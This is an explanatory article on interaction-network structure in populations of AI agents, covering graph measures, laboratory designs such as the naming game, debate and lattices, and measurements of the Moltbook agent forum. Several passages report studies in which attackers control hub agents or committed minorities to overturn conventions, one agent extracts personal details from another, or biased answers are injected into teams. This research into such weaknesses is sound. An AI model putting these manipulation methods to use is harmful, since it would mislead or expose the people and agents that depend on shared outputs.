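# Interaction networks in laboratory and deployed populations of AI agents

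## What is an interaction network, and which of its features matter?

An interaction network records which members of a population can affect which others. Sociologists, biologists and engineers have long drawn such networks for friendships, food webs and power grids. In a population of AI agents (programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions), two agents are linked if one can send the other a message, read its posts or hand it work. The pattern of these links partly determines what the population does.

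*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) compares two simulated populations of ten thousand agents that differ only in which agents can meet. In one, any agent can meet any other. In the other, agents meet only along fixed links, with about half of them having four or five links and a few having dozens. The agents follow word-choice probabilities taken from four language models and play a naming game in which two agents meet, each produces one of two words, and both score if the words match. When any agent can meet any other, all agents occupy the same position, so it makes no difference which ones an attacker controls. With fixed links, attackers trying to overturn a word that the population had already settled on needed to control a median of 3% of the agents if they held the best-connected positions, and 35% if they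 held the least-connected ones.

### The vocabulary

*The structure and function of complex networks*, by the physicist Newman, includes a short glossary because each discipline has its own jargon. The points in a network are nodes and the lines between them are links (Newman calls them "vertices" and "edges"). A link is directed if it runs only one way, as an email does. A node's degree is its number of links. Where links are directed, a node has an in-degree, the number of links that arrive, and an out-degree, the number that leave. Topology means the pattern of links, whatever the nodes are.

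Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows why direction matters. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) drew a link from each commenter to the author of the post. Over twelve days, the largest in-degree was 423 and the largest out-degree was 3,473. Reciprocity, the share of directed links matched by a link in the opposite direction, was about 1%. Some links are missing because the forum's interface returned at most 100 comments per post. The direction of a link records who acted, but influence may run the other way, because the commenter has presumably read the post first.

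The degree distribution gives the share of nodes that have each degree. In many real networks it is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few nodes have a much higher degree than is typical. Passaro and colleagues gave their unequal network of 10,000 agents this kind of distribution. The mean degree was 8.64, but 49.6% of the agents had four or five links, while 2.5% had between 36 and 100. A hub is a node with far more links than most others in the same network. In link analysis, "hub" can also mean a node that points to many important ones, and Price and colleagues use the word that way.

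Path length is the smallest number of links a message must cross between two nodes. Clustering is the tendency of an agent's contacts to be contacts of one another. Newman's main measure of clustering is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples, where a triple is one node with links to two others. It ranges from 0, when no two contacts of any agent are linked, to 1, when all of them are. A second common measure calculates clustering for each node and averages the results, which can give quite a different figure for the same network. Real networks usually score well above random ones of the same size on either measure.

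### One hundred agents, wired three ways

If each of 100 agents is linked to every other, the network has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 links, and any message arrives in one step. If one agent is removed, the remaining 99 can still reach one another directly, so the population loses only that agent's own work.

In a star network of 100 agents, one agent sits in the centre and the other 99 are linked only to it. This takes only 99 links. A message to or from the centre takes one step, and a message between two outer agents takes two. Losing an outer agent leaves the others connected, but losing the centre leaves 99 agents with no links. If one agent fails at random, there is a 1% chance that it is the centre, whereas an attacker who can see the network can target the centre every time.

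Finally, the hundred agents could form two groups of 50, with every pair inside a group linked and a single link, the bridge, joining the groups. Each group has 1,225 links, so the total is 2,451 including the bridge. A message takes one step within a group and up to three between groups: to the near end of the bridge, across it, and on to the recipient. If the population loses either agent at the ends of the bridge, the rest split into groups of 49 and 50 that cannot reach each other. Losing any of the other 98 agents leaves the rest connected.

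| | All-to-all | Star | Two groups, one bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 4,950 | 99 | 2,451 |
| Degrees | 99 for every agent | 99 for the centre, 1 for the rest | 50 for the two bridge agents, 49 for the rest |
| Longest path | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean path | 1 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| Clustering | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Highest modularity | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pairs cut off by the worst single loss | none | all 4,851 that remain | 2,450 of the 4,851 that remain |

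The star and the two groups have almost the same mean path length, although they break in quite different ways. The star's weak point is obvious from degree, but the bridge is hard to spot because the agents at its ends have only one more link than everyone else. The centre of the star has 99 links, but so does every agent in the all-to-all network, which has no hub.

Modularity, in the last row but one, is the measure that picks out the two groups. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, describes it as the number of links inside groups minus the number one would expect by chance, up to a constant factor. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) sets out the form that Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004, which is the easiest to work by hand:

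Q = Σᵢ (eᵢ − aᵢ²)

The sum runs over the groups. For group i, eᵢ is the share of all links that lie inside it, and aᵢ is the share of all link ends that belong to its members. If every link were cut in half and the halves rejoined at random, each agent would keep its degree, and a share of about aᵢ² of the links would fall inside group i. Modularity compares the actual share, eᵢ, with this expected share.

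In the two-group network, each group contains 0.4998 of the links and half of the link ends. Random linking would put 0.25 of the links inside each group, so each contributes 0.2498 to modularity, and the total, Q, is 0.4996. Dividing the all-to-all network the same way puts 0.2475 of the links inside each half, against the same expected 0.25, so Q is −0.005. An undivided network always scores zero, so the all-to-all network scores higher undivided. No division of the star scores above zero either, so modularity does not detect its hub.

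The score also depends on which links the analyst keeps. Price and colleagues linked Moltbook agents that had posted in the same sub-forum. Among the 100 best-connected agents, Q was 0.39. When they dropped every sub-forum with more than 100 members, Q was 0.90.

Real networks with hubs tend to behave like a milder version of the star. Newman describes an experiment by Albert and colleagues on a map of the Internet with about 6,000 nodes. Deleting nodes at random barely changed the distances between the remaining nodes, but deleting the best-connected nodes first increased those distances sharply. In networks like this, removing the best-connected few per cent of nodes typically ends nearly all communication. Broder and colleagues found much the same on the Web but interpreted it as resilience, because an attacker would have to delete every page with more than five links. Newman points out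 that such pages are a small fraction of the Web, so the two results agree.

### Message links and dependency links

The links described so far represent contact between agents. Agents also depend on the model that generates their text, the tools they act with and the host that runs them, and these links form a dependency network. Two agents that never exchange a message may still stop at the same minute because both call the same model. People often confuse the dependency network with the message network, but they fail in different ways.

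Bashan, Parshani and Havlin (2011), in *Percolation in networks composed of connectivity and dependency links*, illustrate the difference with companies. Trade connects companies into a market, and companies with the same owner also depend on each other, because the owner may be unable to finance the rest if one fails. In their model, failures spread in two alternating steps. When nodes fail, their message links are lost, which cuts some other nodes off from the main body of the network. Each failed node then brings down its whole dependency group, including members whose message links are intact. These failures remove more links, and the two steps repeat until no more nodes fail. A chain like this, in which each failure makes others more likely, is called a cascade.

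For a random network the end state has a compact formula. Let k be the mean degree, s the size of each dependency group, and p the share of nodes that survive an initial random removal. The share φ of the original network that still works at the end satisfies

φ = [p · (1 − exp(−kφ))]ˢ

The bracket is the chance that one node survives the removal and keeps a link to the main body. It is raised to the power s because each member of a group keeps working only if all the members do this. With a mean degree of eight and no dependencies (s = 1), the main body shrinks smoothly and vanishes only after 87.5% of the nodes are removed. For dependent pairs, the formula gives a sudden collapse when about 45% of the nodes are removed, and for groups of four, when about 19% are.

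The model only partly fits AI agents. It treats a node as failed once it is cut off from the main body of the network, but an agent that has lost contact with the others may continue its own task. It also makes dependence mutual, whereas an agent's crash does not make its language model fail. *Percolation of networks with directed dependency links* (2016) covers one-way dependence, which is closer to how agents depend on a shared language model. In this case, a node fails when something it relies on fails, even if its other links still connect it to the rest of the network.

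### Contagion and common cause

In a simple contagion, a single contact can be enough to pass something on. Measles is an example, and whether it dies out or spreads widely depends on an epidemic threshold.

A complex contagion spreads to an agent only after several of its contacts have adopted it. Threshold models formalize this rule. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2017) gives the example of the fax machine, which is hardly worth buying until several acquaintances own one.

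In a common-cause failure, a single event causes several things to fail, and the failures "are not consequences of each other", in the ISO wording reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) notes under the standard definition that such failures make redundancy less effective, since the same fault can disable both a component and its spare.

The three behave differently in the two-group network of 100 agents. If one agent picks up something that passes at every contact, all 100 have it within three steps. Under a different rule, an agent adopts something only after two of its contacts have. The textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) uses this rule to show that a single starting agent converts no others. Two starting agents in the same group convert all 50 of its members, but the spread stops there because the agent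 across the bridge has only one contact that has adopted. If all 100 agents run on one model and the model goes down, all 100 stop, as they would in the star or with no message links at all.

Observed failures are harder to attribute to either a message link or a common dependency. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. Blind spots in the shared model could explain this, but so could bad work passed from one agent to the other, or hard missions. The figure was still 79% when the models came from two different vendors. Changing one of the models weakened the association between the agents' failures significantly, which suggests that sharing a model accounts for some of it. But the agents in the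 same-model runs had both a message link and a common dependency, and a count of joint failures does not show how much each contributed.

### What "well-mixed" assumes

A population is well-mixed if any agent may meet any other, which is the same as an all-to-all network. This is an assumption about who meets whom, and it can hold at any population size. Passaro and colleagues simulated well-mixed populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, and the 100 agents of the first example are also well-mixed. A million agents would not be well-mixed if each dealt only with the same four partners.

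In one experiment, agreement depended on whether agents kept the same partners. For the words "young" and "old", agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 never reached agreement in all-to-all populations of 1,000 or more. When each agent had four fixed partners, the population agreed in every run, at every size up to 100,000. When the researchers kept four links per agent but reshuffled the partners before every meeting, agreement disappeared again at all sizes. A network whose partners keep changing is in effect all-to-all, or well-mixed. Size also matters, because well-mixed populations below a critical size agree on this pair too, but adding agents does not make a population with fixed partners well-mixed.

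Reshuffling has this result only where all agents have the same number of links. In a network with hubs, an agent with fifty links still takes part in more meetings than one with four, however often the partners change. An experimenter who draws two agents at random for each round, with equal probability, is therefore choosing a topology that has neither lasting partnerships nor hubs.

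## Which networks do laboratory experiments with AI agents use?

Studies of how AI agents come to share a convention usually draw two agents at random for each round. Passaro and colleagues say that the studies they build on all used well-mixed populations, and that the only networked versions they knew of had 16 agents. Research on debate, teamwork and social simulation uses other networks, but nobody appears to have counted how often each one occurs. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviews 35 simulation papers but sorts them by the social phenomenon they imitate rather than by network.

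Papers also label the same system differently, which would complicate a count. *ST-EVO* (2026) classifies AutoGen, a toolkit for building teams of agents, as a star, while *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) classifies it as a tree. In the Mixture-of-Agents method, agents build on one another's answers. *ST-EVO* lists this method among systems without explicit communication, but *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) treats it as all-to-all because each agent reads every output from the previous round. The experiments below are therefore a selection, and the table sorts them by who can affect whom.

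| Design | Agents | Who meets whom | Hubs | Loosely joined groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 24 to 200 with live models, up to a million with stored probabilities | Any two, redrawn for every meeting | None | None |
| Debate | 2 upwards | Everyone reads everyone | None | None |
| Small team | 4 to 6 | Fixed chain, star, ring, tree or complete graph | Only in stars | None |
| Lattice | 100 to 1,225 | Four fixed neighbours | None | None |
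| Equal-degree network | 16 | Three fixed partners | None | In some |
| Simulated town | 25 upwards | Whoever is nearby | May form by themselves | May form by themselves |

### Random pairs and the naming game

The naming game is a model of how a population can agree on a word without a leader. In the classic version, each agent keeps a list of words for an object. A speaker picks a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

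Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game to language models. Their version, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, replaces the lists with a record of past meetings:

1. The program draws two agents at random.
2. Each agent's language model receives the rules, the permitted names in shuffled order, and a record of the agent's last five meetings, with both players' choices and the points.
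3. Each agent picks a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. Both agents add the meeting to their records, dropping the oldest entry if the record is full, and the program draws a new pair.

The agents are not told that they belong to a population. Their prompt describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, although each agent's partner changes from one meeting to the next. They receive no reward for agreement across the whole group.

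In the main experiments, 24 agents chose among ten letters. With each of four models (three generations of Meta's Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the population settled on a single letter. This happened within 15 population rounds for all but the oldest Llama, where a round is as many meetings as there are agents. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Agents running on Llama 3.1 that could choose only Q or M chose them equally often at first. After a match they almost always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. The imbalance appeared at the third meeting. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 84.8% of the time. An agent with the reverse history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Small asymmetries like this push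 the whole population towards M, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call the strong convention.

The experimenters then tested how easily a settled convention could be overturned. They started every agent with a record full of successful meetings on one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always play the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest such minority that converts everyone else. It ranged from 2% of the population for Llama 3 (1 of 48 agents) to 67% for Llama 2 (16 of 24), and also depended on which letter the minority promoted. The models may not account for all of that range, because the Llama 3 agents also remembered only three meetings instead of five. In Llama 3.1 populations, the weaker convention collapsed even without committed agents.

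#### What group size changes

The number of agents can change the outcome even when everything else stays the same. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated large populations by querying each model in advance. With two words and a record of up to five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different records, so the researchers extracted the probability of each word for every record and let simulated agents draw from those probabilities. Direct runs with the language models gave closely matching results. The university's announcement of the study, by Quadir, gives a range of two to a million agents.

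Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. For every pair of words on which a population could agree, the same word always won above a certain population size. That size was two agents for Llama with the pair "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for the model Qwen with the pair "Black" and "White". A few lucky early matches can decide which word wins in a small population, but their effects average out in a large one.

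Population size could also reverse the result. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so a test with four agents would not have shown the reversal.

For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced simulation with an equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with record k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with record i moves to record k after meeting an agent with record j. The first term subtracts agents whose records have changed, and the sum adds those that have just moved to k. The product xᵢxⱼ is the probability that a meeting pairs records i and j, provided that partners are drawn from the whole population. If agents keep the same partners, their records become related and the product no longer gives this probability.

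Random pairing also prevents what Flint Ashery and colleagues call neighbourhoods of entrenched behaviour. Two groups cannot keep using different words, because agents in one group also get paired with agents in the other. The design therefore cannot show whether a convention would survive in one part of a population after the rest had settled on another. It also has no hubs, or agents with far more connections than the others, for a committed minority to occupy.

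### Debates in which everyone reads everything

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses a two-round version. The agents first answer independently, then each sees all the others' first answers and may revise its own. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

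Debates use an all-to-all network, as do experiments that pair agents at random, but the timing differs. An agent in the naming game hears from one partner at a time, while a debater hears from the whole group at once and can immediately see which answer has a majority. Because every answer reaches everyone in a single step, researchers cannot use a debate to measure how long an error takes to spread or to identify which agents pass it on.

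The same experiment compares debate with a "chain" in which each agent sees the answers of all the agents before it, so every pair is linked, but in one direction only. Losing a middle agent would therefore not split the network, as it would in a chain where agents read only their immediate neighbours. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) recommends drawing a link wherever one agent can see another's output, which would show the difference between the two kinds of chain.

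Some experiments give agents a summary of the group instead of individual answers. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the chance that an agent picks an opinion depends on the balance of opinion in the whole group. The main study used groups of 50 agents, and checks used groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed level or rose slightly, while the agents' built-in bias tended to weaken.

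*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) uses a design between pairwise interaction and full debate. In three of its conditions, it places 8, 16 or 24 agents in random groups of two, three or five and regroups them every round. The fourth condition is a star, in which one fixed agent takes part in every conversation, and it is the only one with a lasting structure.

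### Small teams on chains, stars and rings

Experiments on teams of agents usually fix the links and compare several network shapes. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a synthetic document containing personal details and had another try to extract them while the team worked on an ordinary task. Teams of four, five or six agents exchanged messages for up to ten rounds on six networks: a complete graph, a circle, a chain, a tree, a star, and a star whose outer agents also form a ring. The researchers also varied the positions of the attacker and its target. More details leaked when links were dense and the two agents were close together.

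With four agents, two of the six networks are identical, because a centre joined to a ring of three is the complete graph. With five agents, the chain and the star both have four links, so comparing them is fair. The complete graph has ten, so any difference in results between it and the star could come from the extra links or from the lack of a hub.

In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) used teams of five agents on fully connected, mesh, star, chain and cycle networks. They replaced one or more agents' answers with biased ones and counted how many later decisions changed. In the star, replacing the central agent's answer had more effect than replacing an outer agent's. The fully connected and mesh teams discussed each case for three rounds, while the chain and cycle teams passed decisions along in sequence, so these networks differed in the timing of messages as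 well as in their links.

The hub of a five-agent star is 20% of the population. An attacker who controls it has both the best position and a fifth of all the agents, so the experiment cannot separate the two advantages. In the 10,000-agent network that Passaro and colleagues simulated, 20% would be 2,000 agents. The star also has no communities. Two triangular communities joined by a bridge require at least six agents, and none of Liu and colleagues' six shapes has that form.

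### Lattices and other fixed networks

On a lattice, each agent occupies a point on a grid and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed between 100 and 576 identical agents on square grids, and up to 1,225 for one of the three models. The edges wrap around, so every agent has four neighbours. Each agent holds the state "yes" or "no". The program picks an agent at random, gives its model the four neighbours' states, asks which state it would like, and records the reply. One sweep is as many updates as there are agents. Temperature is the setting for randomness in a model's replies. Near the temperature where agreement starts to break down, a run on a grid of side L lasts about 2L² sweeps. De Nobili repeated each setting at least six times, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" in half the runs.

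To separate the neighbours' influence from the model's own preference, he fitted the replies to

log-odds of the favoured answer = 2(h + Jk)

where k is the number of neighbours holding that answer minus the number holding the other, J is the strength of their influence, and h is the model's bias. For Llama 3.1 at the lowest temperature, J was about 0.35 and h about 2.8. With all four neighbours against the favoured answer, k is −4, and the formula still gives a 94% chance of choosing it. The agents ended up agreeing, but mostly because they shared a bias. Rewiring the grid would have changed little, because the neighbours hardly mattered.

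Agents on a lattice keep the same partners, and paths across the network are long, but there are no hubs or real communities. A high modularity score can wrongly suggest that communities exist. Dividing a 20-by-20 grid with wrapped edges into sixteen square blocks gives a score of 0.74, although the agents in a block are no more tightly linked than those in any other patch of the same shape.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared cooperation on a lattice of 625 agents, each with four neighbours, and on a more uneven network of 604 agents, each with between 2 and 16 links. The agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent earns more by defecting against a partner who cooperates, but both earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. Agents cooperated 29% of the time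 on the lattice and 31% on the uneven network, while humans on the same networks cooperated 37% and 41% of the time. Topology made little difference to the average for either population. The researchers chose the model, Llama 4, because it came closest to the human average among nine candidates, but its agents responded to their neighbours' choices differently from the human players.

Other experiments vary the pattern of links but give every agent the same number of them. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game on eight networks of 16 agents, each with three partners. A run lasted 1,600 meetings, or 200 per agent on average. They call four of the networks centralized because of their bridges and local clusters, but none has a hub with more links than the other agents. Experiments on these networks can test the effect of a bridge,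 but not the effect of one agent having ten times as many contacts as another.

### Simulated towns

The best-known early experiment, *Generative Agents* by Park and colleagues (2023), placed 25 agents in a virtual town called Smallville (*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, 2026) and let them choose whom to interact with. Agents in such a town have roles, memories and daily routines, and they form links when they meet. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) describes this as the first stage of social simulation with language models, when most studies had fewer than 1,000 agents. Later platforms support 100,000 or even a million agents. Most of these simulators use social networks that do not change during the run, according to *DynamiX* (2025).

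Agents in a simulated town form their own links, so hubs and groups can appear without instruction from the experimenter. This also makes it hard to tell how much an agent's position in the network affects its influence. If a popular agent spreads a rumour widely, the reason may be its many contacts, but whatever made it popular may also make it persuasive. An experimenter could test this by placing different agents in the same position, but not while the agents choose their own links.

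If all agents can read a common noticeboard, even a sparse star network is in effect all-to-all. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compares several kinds of network without such a noticeboard, letting agents communicate only with direct neighbours. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) cites a classification that treats a shared message pool as a separate structure.

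### Why these designs prevail

Researchers often reuse a network because they already know how people behave on it. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert took their eight networks from a human experiment by Mason and Watts. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) uses the same eight for a search task, with the human results as a reference. In the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues could compare their critical masses (the share of a group needed to overturn a convention) with the 25% found in experiments on people. Reusing a network also means keeping its size, which the original researchers chose for human volunteers.

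Networks are easier to analyse mathematically when every agent has an equivalent position. The equation for random pairs needs only the share of agents with each record, not a separate variable for each agent. The wrapped lattice is also easier to analyse because physicists have an exact solution for magnets arranged that way when no outside field acts on them. Models can also describe less regular networks. El and colleagues fitted a model of social pressure to groups of 32 agents on random networks, and it also predicted agents' opinions in kinds of network it had not been fitted to. But a fitted model of this kind has to follow each agent separately.

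Cost limits the number of agents most directly. One round of the naming game takes two model calls per agent, so 100,000 agents would need 200,000 calls. On De Nobili's lattice, a run with 576 agents near the point where agreement breaks down takes about 660,000 calls, which is practical with the small models he ran on his own hardware. To save money, Liu and colleagues tested only a third of the possible attacker and target positions on the tree, even though their teams had at most six agents.

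Small populations also have a statistical advantage. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) runs 100 agents for 30 rounds on a heavy-tailed network, which takes about three minutes on one consumer graphics card. Each run counts as one observation of the whole network, so extra computing time is more useful for adding runs than for adding agents. This works for comparing averages, but a small population limits how much agents can differ in degree, the number of links each one has. In the networks that Passaro and colleagues generated, degrees range from four to the square root of the population size. The maximum is therefore 100 with 10,000 agents and ten with 100 agents. With 16 agents it is four, so every agent would have the same number of links.

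## What networks do deployed agents form when they communicate?

In most laboratory experiments, the researcher decides which agents can meet. On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, nobody assigned partners, and a public interface let researchers download what the agents wrote. Researchers have measured Moltbook more than any other network of deployed agents.

Agents on Moltbook post in topical sub-forums, comment on posts, reply to comments and vote, while the site's rules allow humans only to watch. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, a framework that wakes each one every few hours to look at the site and decide whether to write something. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports one post on 27 January 2026 and about 7,400 on 30 January. A security breach then forced the site offline for about 44 hours. Meta later acquired the site, according to *Exploring Agent Interactions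 in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026). The data in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) end in May, when agents were still posting.

The forum changed quickly. In the first three and a half days, 94.6% of posts received at least one comment, but Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MoltNet* that 65.6% of posts over the first month received none. By the end of that month, 57.2% of all posts were commands for minting and trading a token; the share was 96% on 9 February. Most of the network measurements come from before 9 February, so they describe the forum when it was new and receiving a burst of publicity.

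### Who posts and who gets noticed

Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments by 15,083 active accounts over twelve days. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If account i has xᵢ upvotes, and the mean over n accounts is x̄, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two accounts, divided by twice the mean. It is 0 if all accounts have the same number and approaches 1 if one account has everything.

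The Gini coefficient was 0.992 for upvotes received, 0.926 for comments written and 0.601 for posts written. The coefficient would be 1 − f if a fraction f of accounts shared everything equally and the rest had nothing. Upvotes were therefore as unequal as if 0.8% of accounts had split them all equally, and posts as if 40% had. A few accounts cause much of this difference, since the coefficient for upvotes falls to 0.837 without the 16 accounts that received the most.

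Votes are a questionable measure of attention, though. One post had 886,840 upvotes, almost sixty times the number of accounts that posted or commented. Either many accounts that never did either voted, or somebody automated the voting. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that a simple loop could register more agents, with no limit on the rate. The forum publishes vote totals but not who voted, so researchers can't use votes to link accounts. The network studies use comments instead, because comments have named authors.

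The first quarter of agents to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter received 1.9. This gap looks like the result of popular accounts attracting more attention because they are already popular. But the early agents also had more days to collect votes, and Price and colleagues did not correct for that.

### Popular authors and prolific commenters

The comment network has hubs that receive comments from many agents and hubs that comment on many agents, but they are mostly different accounts. The largest in-degree, 423, belongs to an agent called eudaemon_0, which commented on 401 others. The account with the largest out-degree commented on 3,473. Price and colleagues also scored agents on attracting comments from active commenters and on commenting on sought-after authors, and no agent ranked in the top twenty on both. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise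 of AI Agent Communities*, found a weak correlation of 0.21 between in-degree and out-degree in a larger snapshot.

A hub in this network can be an account that receives comments from many others (high in-degree) or one that comments on many others (high out-degree). A popular author's text has reached its commenters and perhaps many more agents, since the data do not record agents that read a post without commenting. An account that comments on 3,473 authors has placed text in many threads, but it is unknown whether anyone reads it. In-degree is the relevant measure if the concern is a harmful instruction in a popular post, and out-degree is the relevant measure if the concern is spam in the comments.

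Prolific commenters also make the network look more compact than it is. When direction is ignored, the mean path between agents is about three steps in Price and colleagues' data and 2.39 in the snapshot that Li, Ma and colleagues used. The best-connected agent in that snapshot was linked to 16,879 of the 22,021 agents, or about three-quarters, which puts roughly half of all pairs within two steps of each other. But many of these short routes run against the direction of the comments. In the twelve-day network, 99.9% of agents are connected, directly or through others, if direction is ignored, but only 18.2% belong to the largest group in which every agent can reach every other by following the direction of the links.

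Timing also rules out some paths through the network. The median account's first and last recorded actions were 2.48 minutes apart, and 46.3% of accounts acted exactly once. A network built from twelve days of comments therefore links many agents that were never present at the same time. Something can pass from A to B to C only if A reaches B before B reaches C, and the published path lengths do not account for this order.

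Most commenters (63%) each wrote in only one sub-forum, while one account commented in 250. Many of the agents that stayed in one sub-forum were probably in the same one, because a sub-forum called "general" held 67.8% of all posts in Holtz's data. The agents therefore don't necessarily divide into small groups.

### How it differs from human networks

Assortativity is the correlation between the degrees of the agents at the two ends of a link. It is positive if well-connected agents link mainly to one another, and negative if they link mainly to agents with few contacts. It is often slightly positive in human social networks, but for Moltbook's comment network it is negative in every study that reports a figure, ranging from −0.09 to −0.21.

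Some of this could result simply from the network having hubs. An agent with thousands of contacts runs out of other hubs to link to, so most of its contacts must be minor accounts. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, tested for this with a degree-preserving null model. They took the network of 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed links and repeatedly swapped the ends of links at random, so that each agent kept its in-degree and out-degree but got new partners. The real network had more negative assortativity and higher modularity than the shuffled ones. The higher modularity means that the agents fall into groups more than their degrees alone would produce.

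The groups were also more equal in size than in the shuffled networks. This is better evidence of loosely joined groups than a modularity score alone, because a network can score well without having real communities, as the lattice example showed. It does not explain why the groups exist. Agents might prefer certain partners, or they might comment in the sub-forum where they happen to be.

The evidence on clustering is less clear. Hou and Ji report more clustering than in the shuffled networks, but they also found fewer triangles than in the shuffled networks when they sampled 5,000 agents, and they do not reconcile the two results. The two standard measures of clustering also give different values. Holtz obtained 0.470 by averaging over agents and 0.043 for the network as a whole. A hub with 1,000 contacts adds 499,500 triples to the whole-network calculation, few of them closed, but counts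 as only one agent in the average.

### What counts as a link

These numbers depend on what researchers count as a link between two agents, so none of them is the definitive description of the Moltbook network. That choice affects the numbers more than any property of the agents that researchers have measured so far.

| What joins two agents | Study | Agents | Reciprocity | Assortativity | Modularity |
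|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comment on a post | Price and colleagues | 14,067 | 1.0% | −0.09 | 0.30* |
| A comment or a reply, first 3.5 days | Holtz | 5,981 | 19.7% | −0.21 | 0.30 |
| A comment or a reply, to 4 February | Li, Ma and colleagues | 22,021 | 12.9% | −0.19 | not given |
| Posting in the same sub-forum | Price and colleagues | 10,191 | no direction | +0.81 | 0.65* |
| The same, without sub-forums of over 100 members | Price and colleagues | 804 | no direction | not given | 0.90 |

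*Calculated at resolution 2. The 0.65 also uses only the strongest tenth of the links.

Drawing a link between agents that post in the same sub-forum connects every pair of agents within each sub-forum. Because one sub-forum is enormous, this produces 32 million links, or 62% of all possible pairs, whereas the comment network has 0.06% of its possible directed links. The assortativity also changes sign, because each agent in the big sub-forum is linked to thousands of others that also have thousands of links.

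Even modularity scores from the same paper may not be directly comparable, because analysts can add a resolution setting γ to the formula, which then becomes Q = Σᵢ (eᵢ − γaᵢ²). Raising γ penalises large groups and favours smaller ones. Price and colleagues used γ = 2 for the 0.30 and the 0.65, and the standard γ = 1 for the 0.90. The division of 100 agents into two groups with one bridge scores 0.50 at γ = 1, but 0.9996 − 2 × 0.5, or just below zero, at γ = 2. The increase from 0.65 to 0.90 therefore reflects a change in γ as well as a change of network.

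The network that scores 0.90 also leaves out most of the population. Its 804 agents, shown in the last row, are 8% of those that posted, and they form 99 small, tight groups. In the network that scores 0.65, one group contains 7,291 agents and the median group has four. The 0.90 score doesn't show that Moltbook as a whole is fragmented, because it describes only the agents that remain once the main gathering place is removed.

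Comment links are better than shared sub-forums for following text from one agent to another, because each comment is a response to something specific. Posting in the same sub-forum shows only that two agents may have seen the same page. Comment links give a moderate modularity of about 0.30, and Ting and colleagues found a similar value of 0.35 in a small sample of 3,050 posts. In Price and colleagues' version of the comment network, 69.6% of the links (ignoring direction) connect different groups, so text could spread beyond the group where it started by many routes.

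#### Why reciprocity ranges from 1% to 20%

Most of the gap between the first two rows may come from differences in the data rather than in how agents behave. Price and colleagues could see only comments on posts. If A comments on B's post and B answers underneath, their network includes the link from A to B but not the reply. Holtz counted both. His network has 70,145 directed links between 63,246 pairs, so about 6,900 pairs wrote to each other in both directions. His data also included roughly 8,000 replies to comments, enough to supply the return link in most of those pairs.

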